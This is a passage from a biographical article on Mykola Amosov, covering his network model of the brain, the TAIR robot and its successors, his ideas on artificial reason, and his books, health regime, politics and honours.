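The network's short-term memory is the temporary activity of its units, and its long-term memory lies in the links between them. Links carry activity more easily the more often the brain uses them, and they fade with disuse. This also allows a simple kind of prediction. If A has often led to B and then C, then when A occurs, the units for B and C become active before either has happened.

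With so many links, a single scene would activate many units at once, and the animal could not act sensibly. Amosov supposed that the brain has a "system of amplification and inhibition", which boosts the most active unit and suppresses the others. He equated this process with attention, which he called the first stage of consciousness. In his account, the suppressed units stay weakly active and gather information that may matter later. He considered this activity the subconscious, a way of processing information rather than a separate part of the brain.

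He stated the rule only in words. The following illustration uses his scene of an animal faced with a wolf, a sheep and a river, but the numbers are invented.

| Step | Wolf | Sheep | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal sees the scene | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Fear adds 0.3 to the wolf | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The system adds 0.2 to the strongest unit and halves the others | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The wolf unit passes activity along its links | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

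The sheep is the easiest to see, but fear makes the wolf unit the strongest, so the animal attends to the wolf. It has escaped across water before, so the link from wolf to river has a weight of 0.6, while the link from wolf to sheep has a weight of only 0.1. When the wolf unit passes on its activity of 1.0, the river unit gains 0.6 and the sheep unit gains 0.1. If the wolf then goes behind a tree and its unit drops to 0.5, the river unit becomes the strongest. The animal's attention has shifted from a danger to a way out, without any central part of the brain working out a plan. If the animal escapes, the link from wolf to river becomes stronger.

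Feelings decide the result in this example, and Amosov described them as the amplifying system's source of "nervous energy". He offered no way to measure that energy, so a modeller can explain almost any choice afterwards by assuming that the feeling behind it was strong enough.

In Amosov's model, human decisions take more steps. A person imagines several possible actions and estimates how pleasant or unpleasant each would be. Amosov included society in the individual mind by giving each person models of other people, usually those close to him. The person uses these models to imagine how each action would make the others feel, which affects his own feelings in turn. He compares the results in memory and chooses the action with the best balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

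*The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department* describes the reaction of Soviet scientists to the 1965 book as "weakly aggressive". For years the official view of the brain had rested on Ivan Pavlov's theory of conditioned reflexes. By then, a long dispute in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy") had weakened Pavlov's followers, and psychologists had begun to describe thinking as information processing. The official doctrines still had influence, but nobody banned the book or stopped the department's work, which would have been unthinkable five or ten years earlier, according to the same history. Amosov's seat in the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, also helped make his theories acceptable. The cool reception may therefore have had as much to do with old loyalties as with the weaknesses of the hypothesis.

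The department then tried to build working networks from the theory. Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues (1973), in *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks*, proposed models of planning, decision making, forming complex concepts and judging situations, and described some experiments. In a semantic network, nodes stand for concepts and links for relations between them. The six authors included A. M. Kasatkin, L. M. Kasatkina and Ernst Kussul, who wanted to try such networks outside the computer.

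### TAIR

Kussul proposed building robots. Amosov strongly objected to what he saw as a digression into hardware, although he was an engineer who had designed his own heart-lung machine. He wanted to model the whole mind, and steering a robot around a tree requires very little of it. His staff talked him into building the robots.

Between 1972 and 1975 they built TAIR, short for Transport Automatic Integral Robot, under Kussul's direction. It was a three-wheeled motorised cart with a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its neural network was a physical circuit, not a program running on a computer. Each node was a small transistor circuit and each link was a resistor. A lower resistance made one node act more strongly on the next, so the choice of resistors determined how the robot responded to its sensors.

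The team tested TAIR in the park beside the heart clinic. They gave it the coordinates of a point, and it had to drive there without hitting people, trees or benches. Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko presented the design in *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (1975) at the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi, where the team also showed a short film of the robot. Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina contributed a companion paper, *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independant Control* (1975).

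*The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department* calls TAIR the first autonomous transport robot in the USSR. It reports that the robot avoided obstacles and headed for its goal, but doesn't give the number of test runs or collisions. The tests showed that a network of transistors and resistors could steer a vehicle through a real park without a human driver. They also showed how complicated that setting is for a robot, and the team concluded that it needed networks that could learn. A resistor's value doesn't change with use, so TAIR apparently could not strengthen its links through use, which was how learning worked in Amosov's theory.

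The team built MALYSH ("Kid") in 1979 to study robots that could learn. STAR (1980–1981) was a test bed for the controls of a much larger robot based on a commercial loading truck. *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network* (Gol'tsev and Kussul', 1982) dealt with steering a robot among obstacles. The last of the series was MAVR (1984–1986), which the Soviet Ministry of Defence ordered for rough ground. The designers put its control circuits inside its barrel-shaped wheels to protect them. By then the network ran on an onboard computer.

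The party and government had encouraged robotics in the 1980s, but Soviet industry could not use such advanced machines effectively, and interest faded. The department moved on to expert systems, programs that give advice based on a specialist's knowledge. Specialists often cannot put their judgement into exact rules, so the group wrote VESTA, a program that helped specialists express it as a neural network. The network then became a tool for supporting decisions.

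Kussul took over the department when Amosov left. Several of its members continued with his ideas. In 2013, Amosov's centenary year, Kasatkina, Kasatkin, A. D. Goltsev and D. A. Rachkovskij wrote about them in *The implementation of the ideas of Academician N. M. Amosov*. Goltsev had worked on robot steering with Kussul.

### Artificial reason

Amosov's break from surgery in 1982 lasted only three months, partly because Borys Paton, the president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, remarked that cybernetics had more words than deeds. Amosov's robot TAIR had driven round a park seven years earlier, but his robots were still prototypes and fell far short of his plans for the science, whereas in surgery he could see results the same day.

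In the 1968 booklet, Amosov argued that a computer model could be "smarter" than all the scientists who had built it. Each scientist understood one part of a system, and in the past only a genius could have put the parts together in his head. Now each could write his part as a program, and the combined model might reveal effects that none of them had foreseen.

Amosov distinguished "artificial intellect" from "artificial reason", the title of his 1969 book. An artificial intellect would process meaning without emotions. It would read scientific papers, which were already appearing faster than people could follow them, but would have no will or creativity of its own. Artificial reason was his name for a machine that models the whole mind. He saw no barrier in principle to building such a machine, since he believed that what matters in a living system is its program and that other materials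 could carry out the same program. His classification of complex systems runs from the cell through the organism to human society, and ends with a hypothetical system of machines that could organise themselves and spread without limit, though he added that this last type might never come about.

He also wanted computers to help govern. Glushkov had proposed managing the Soviet economy with a model that would correct its plan as results came in, and Amosov hoped to use similar models to compare whole societies by their citizens' happiness, their stability and their capacity for progress. He doubted that anyone could plan far ahead, because people keep inventing things that no model contains. He wrote that human planners have limited knowledge, see things subjectively and get carried away by their own ideas. He thought machines would share the first two faults but might avoid the third. He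 was not sure even of this, because a machine that learns changes its original program, and he thought people would have to regulate that learning.

In 1973 Amosov went to a conference at Stanford University, where he heard researchers predict human-level artificial intelligence within 20 to 30 years. Late in life he called those forecasts a delusion. He was right about the dates, since in 2003, 30 years after the conference and a year after his death, no machine came close to a human mind. AI has since matched human experts in many kinds of work, about two decades later than the researchers expected.

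## Books, public life and honours

Amosov also wrote for people outside medicine and cybernetics, and he began because of a death in his operating room. In the autumn of 1962 he operated on a girl with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the weakened wall of the body's main artery. It had formed after an earlier operation to close her ductus arteriosus. She bled to death on the table. According to the museum guide, Amosov blamed himself for failing to foresee or recognise the danger. He wanted to tell somebody, and the next morning he wrote a description of the day.

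### The Thoughts and the Heart

His description became "The First Day", the start of *The Thoughts and the Heart* (*Mysli i serdtse*). Amosov revised it for a long time because he feared people would misunderstand and condemn him. He showed it to three friends, writers and surgeons, who told him to go on, and he finished the book in about a year. Its central figure is Amosov himself, who thinks about his profession, the limits of medicine and a surgeon's responsibility when a patient dies. Some readers complained that he was exposing the profession's faults in public, and others admired him for leaving nothing out.

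Lupalo also traces his writing to the many deaths in the clinic, but the diary entry she quotes probably dates from after 1962. It mentions 24 operations a day, about three times the clinic's average even in 1980.

The magazine *Nauka i zhizn* ("Science and Life") printed the text without changes. *Roman-gazeta*, a cheap periodical that carried whole novels, then reprinted it. Amosov already had a Lenin Prize and a seat in parliament, which may have reassured the editors. Lupalo and Gooch date the book to 1965. According to the museum guide, it has been translated into 30 languages and has had more than 30 editions.

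The print-run figures conflict. One passage of the guide gives a total of more than 10 million copies for the two periodicals. Another gives seven million for Amosov's later book *My Health System*, including printings in magazines, and about the same for *The Thoughts and the Heart*. Neither passage breaks the total down, so "several million" is the safest description. Gooch gives the seven million figure for *Modeling of thinking and the mind*, which he takes for a fitness guide. That book presents Amosov's theory of the brain as a network, so Gooch has probably confused it with one of the health books.

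Simon and Schuster published the American edition in New York as *The Open Heart* (1966). Gooch dates it to 1967, but a library catalogue and AmSECT's reading list for people who run heart-lung machines, *1960s Books on Cardiac Surgery and Extracorporeal Circulation*, both give 1966. The London publisher Spearman published *Russian Surgeon* (1966), apparently the same book under another title. George St. George translated it, and the author's name appears as "Amosoff". Lupalo lists *The Open Heart* as a separate work, but it is the English translation of *The Thoughts and the Heart*.

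An obituary notice, *Amosov, N(ikolai) M(ikhailovich) 1913-2002*, describes the translation as a rare view of a Soviet surgeon's daily life for Western readers of the 1960s. The museum guide quotes praise from *The Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *New York Times*, but an institute named after Amosov had little reason to include hostile reviews. Amosov wrote that he had become famous but not rich. He earned very little from the foreign editions because the Soviet Union had not signed the copyright convention.

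### Fiction, memoirs and monographs

Amosov's science-fiction novel *Notes from the Future* appeared in *Nauka i zhizn* in 1965 and as a Russian book in 1967. St. George's English translation followed in 1970. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Amosov, N*, a man with leukaemia has himself frozen and wakes in 1991, when doctors can cure him. He then reflects, "somewhat heavily" according to the entry, on a new world where immortality has become possible.

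The novel took patient cooling, a technique from Amosov's own operating room, much further. Surgeons cool a patient only briefly and keep the tissues above freezing, because ice crystals destroy cells. In reality, by 1991 doctors could cure many children with leukaemia, but nobody had revived a frozen person.

*PPG-2266* (1975), titled *PPG-2266: A Surgeon's War* in English, is his memoir of the wartime field hospital. He wrote that his staff had not let a single man die of bleeding. This is a large claim for a hospital that took in 40,000 wounded, and it rests on his word. According to the museum guide, the Union of Soviet Writers admitted him in 1974 for this memoir and *The Thoughts and the Heart*, a year before the memoir was published. Perhaps part of it came out earlier, or one of the dates is a year off.

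The guide dates *The Book of Happiness and Miseries* to 1979. It is apparently the original of *Against All Odds*, which the Kyiv publisher Dnipro issued in 1990 in Alexander Kadyrov's English translation. The subtitle, "a book of joy and sorrow with diary and digressions", reflects Amosov's mix of diary and more general reflections.

*Voices of the Times* (1998) is his late autobiography. The English part of the guide dates it to 1995, but the Ukrainian part and Bogomolets National Medical University's *Mykola Amosov* (2014) both give 1998. The university's book quotes a passage about his first operation on a narrowed mitral valve. Amosov had just put his finger into the valve when the patient, who was under local anaesthesia, lost consciousness and began to die. He quickly separated the leaflets and revived the patient. He then thought that if the first patient died, no others would come,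 and this fright made him change to general anaesthesia.

The main scientific monographs are:

- *Essays on Thoracic Surgery* (1958)
- *Modeling of thinking and the mind* (1965; English edition 1967)
- *Artificial Reason* (1969)

Amosov wrote 19 monographs. Counts of his scientific papers range from more than 400 to more than 650, possibly because some counts include popular articles.

### Limits and loads

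Amosov's books on health include *Thoughts on Health*, *Overcoming Old Age* (1996) and *My Health System* (1997). The museum guide dates the first to 1977 in one place and 1980 in another. He called his method a system of "limits and loads", with limits on food and loads from physical exercise and "hardening" (getting the body used to cold). He added time for rest and the ability to use it, and considered all four equally necessary.

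He argued that most illness is the fault of the sick person, not of nature or society. His own practice is a strong objection to this. Many of his patients were children born with holes in their hearts, which exercise and diet could not have prevented, and others had valves scarred by rheumatic fever. His claim is more plausible for illnesses caused by overeating and inactivity.

Amosov wrote that people get used to feeling well and stop noticing it, so a healthy person can still be unhappy. But he thought that a sick person could not be happy.

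Amosov started running in the early 1970s, when his wife brought home a Doberman that needed two walks a day. A booklet on running by the American doctor Kenneth Cooper had just come out, and Amosov decided to use the walks for exercise. In 1985 he developed complete heart block, in which the electrical signal from the atria no longer reaches the ventricles and the heart beats too slowly. Surgeons fitted a pacemaker that December. By mid-February he was directing the institute, operating and running again.

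The pacemaker failed in the autumn of 1993, and doctors replaced it. Soon after his eightieth birthday that December, he grew tired and had difficulty walking. He reasoned that ageing weakens the urge to make an effort, so an old person moves less, loses muscle and then finds movement even harder. He decided to break this circle by forcing himself to move a great deal. He doubled his usual routine of 1,000 exercise movements to 2,000 a day, half of them with dumbbells, and ran five kilometres daily.

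He felt well for two or three years. Then he became short of breath and later had angina, chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood. He had known for years that his aortic valve, the outlet from the left ventricle to the body, was faulty, and it was getting worse. Neither his own institute nor the Moscow clinics replaced this valve and bypassed the coronary arteries in patients over eighty. In May 1999 a German surgeon, whom the guide calls R. Kerfer of Düsseldorf, gave him a biological valve and two bypass grafts. (Gooch dates the operation to about 1998 and calls the valve mitral, but the guide's account is much more detailed and comes from heart surgeons.)

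Amosov was home in three weeks. In the autumn he resumed his 1,000 movements and walking, though he still walked badly. He gradually increased the exercises to 3,000 movements and worked up to running for 45 minutes. According to the guide, the effects of old age receded a second time, and he stayed fairly well for about two years.

The centenary article of 2013 calls this an experiment in "rejuvenation", but the evidence does not support that word. Amosov's reports of how he felt show that a man of eighty with a pacemaker and a faulty valve could keep up a very heavy exercise routine for two or three years, but not that he aged more slowly, because nobody knows how he would have felt without the extra exercise. Training can strengthen muscles weakened by disuse and make an old person more active without changing how the body ages. The second improvement is even harder to interpret, because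 he had a new valve and better blood flow to his heart, and patients normally regain strength in the months after such an operation.

His case is also a poor guide for other old people. He had been running for twenty years, and most 80-year-olds could not start with 2,000 movements. Hard exercise can be dangerous for someone with a badly narrowed aortic valve. A proper test would randomly assign many old people to heavy or ordinary exercise and compare their strength, illnesses and deaths over several years.

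In the spring of 2002 he had a small stroke, which did not affect his mind. He gave his last lecture that July, to students of the Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, and died on 12 December after a massive heart attack. Gooch names a stroke as the cause of death, perhaps because of the one in the spring.

### From deputy to critic

Amosov entered the Supreme Soviet in 1962 and won re-election three times, though he never joined the Communist Party. Tsyban (2013), in *Нагороди Національної академії наук України* ("Awards of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine"), dates his service to 1962–1979, but Gooch says it ended in 1970. Some accounts give him five terms, probably because they include the seat he won in 1989.

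The parliament met twice a year for two or three days, so deputies did their practical work at home. Amosov saw members of the public once a week. Between four and ten people came each time, mostly about housing, and he wrote to officials on their behalf. To his surprise, the letters helped in about half the cases.

From the late 1960s he also gave public lectures, first in Kyiv and then in Moscow, Leningrad and the Baltic republics. He spoke about health, artificial intelligence and socialism, and audiences asked mostly about health. The museum guide suggests he enjoyed the applause and the chance to speak close to the limits of what was permitted, since his position as a deputy gave him some protection from the KGB.

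In 1988, under Gorbachev's policy of openness, the weekly *Literaturnaya gazeta* published what Amosov called his manifesto, a statement of his views on human nature, society and socialism. He criticised the Soviet system but hoped to reform it into "socialism with a human face". The following year he stood in Kyiv as an independent and won a seat in the Congress of People's Deputies, a new parliament chosen in partly competitive elections. He had declared support for the People's Movement of Ukraine, a reform movement that later campaigned for independence.

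He then served in the smaller Supreme Soviet, where he had access to secret statistics, and he lost faith in reformed socialism. He later described the critical part of his manifesto as very bold for its time and its social proposals as helpless. He dated his change of mind to 1990–1992, though the Soviet parliament no longer existed by the end of 1991. In 1992 he set out his revised ideas in an article, "My Worldview", which he expanded for the rest of his life.

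Amosov was similarly harsh about the war in his late autobiography. He wrote that Soviet losses were three or four times Germany's and that nothing could justify them. He still gave the party credit for moving factories east and raising production.

### Honours

| Year | Honour | Field or kind of honour |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Lenin Prize | Lung surgery |
| 1969 | Full member of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences | Physiology and biochemistry |
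| 1973 | Hero of Socialist Labour | Highest Soviet title for civilian work |
| 1978 | State Prize of Ukraine | Biocybernetics |
| 1988 | State Prize of Ukraine | Heart surgery |
| 1993 | Full member of the Academy of Medical Sciences of Ukraine | Medicine |
| 1997 | State Prize of Ukraine | Biocybernetics |

The Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's page *Amosov Mykola Mykhailovych* lists the prizes of 1978 and 1988 as USSR State Prizes. Tsyban, who worked from personnel files in the Academy's archive, lists both as Ukrainian, as does the museum guide for the 1978 prize. Amosov shared the two biocybernetics prizes with colleagues.

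Minor planet 2948 was named after him in 1984. More than 5,000 people, including President Leonid Kuchma, attended the memorial ceremony the day after Amosov died. The guide quotes an elderly woman who marvelled that he had done so much for Ukraine though he was not Ukrainian. In 2008 television viewers voted him second in the *Greatest Ukrainians* poll, behind Yaroslav the Wise, the eleventh-century ruler of Kyiv. The vote reflected his popularity, which owed much to his books and lectures as well as his surgery.

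In September 2012 Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, adopted a resolution for his centenary that proposed making 2013 the Year of Mykola Amosov in medicine. The Academy's publishing house, Akademperiodyka (2013), reissued *The Thoughts and the Heart* in Ukrainian with articles about him.

### The institute and the prize since 2003

The Ukrainian government named the heart institute after Amosov by order no. 128-r of 12 March 2003. The Academy of Sciences founded the Amosov Prize by resolution no. 138 of 28 May 2003. The museum guide dates the prize to 2007, perhaps because the Academy rewrote the rules for all its named prizes that year.

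The Academy's page on the prize lists two fields. The first covers biocybernetics, artificial intelligence and information technology, and the second covers heart surgery, vascular surgery and transplantation. The Academy's 2025 call for entries offered the prize in the first field, but on 25 February 2026 the Academy awarded it to Borys Todurov, Sofiia Chaikovska and Serhii Sudakevych for their work on heart transplantation during the war with Russia. The Academy's 2026 booklet of laureates has the description of the first field above their names. This is probably a mistake, because the award went through the department responsible for the medical field. The three surgeons work on heart transplantation at a different Kyiv hospital, the Heart Institute of the Ministry of Health. Amosov prepared to perform the operation in the late 1960s but gave it up.

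Amosov's institute opened a museum in 2020 in the old building where he had worked. On 5 December 2025 it held the twelfth Amosov Readings, a conference for surgeons and scientists, and marked seventy years since his first heart operation. According to *Greetings to our colleagues. The 12th Amosov Readings were held* (2025), the building where he performed that operation has been in disrepair for more than 25 years, though the operating lamp is still there. The institute's director, Lazoryshynets, told the conference that the state health service pays the medical academy's hospitals too little for complex operations. He described outdated equipment and a serious staff shortage, and warned that the quality of care was at risk, especially for soldiers.
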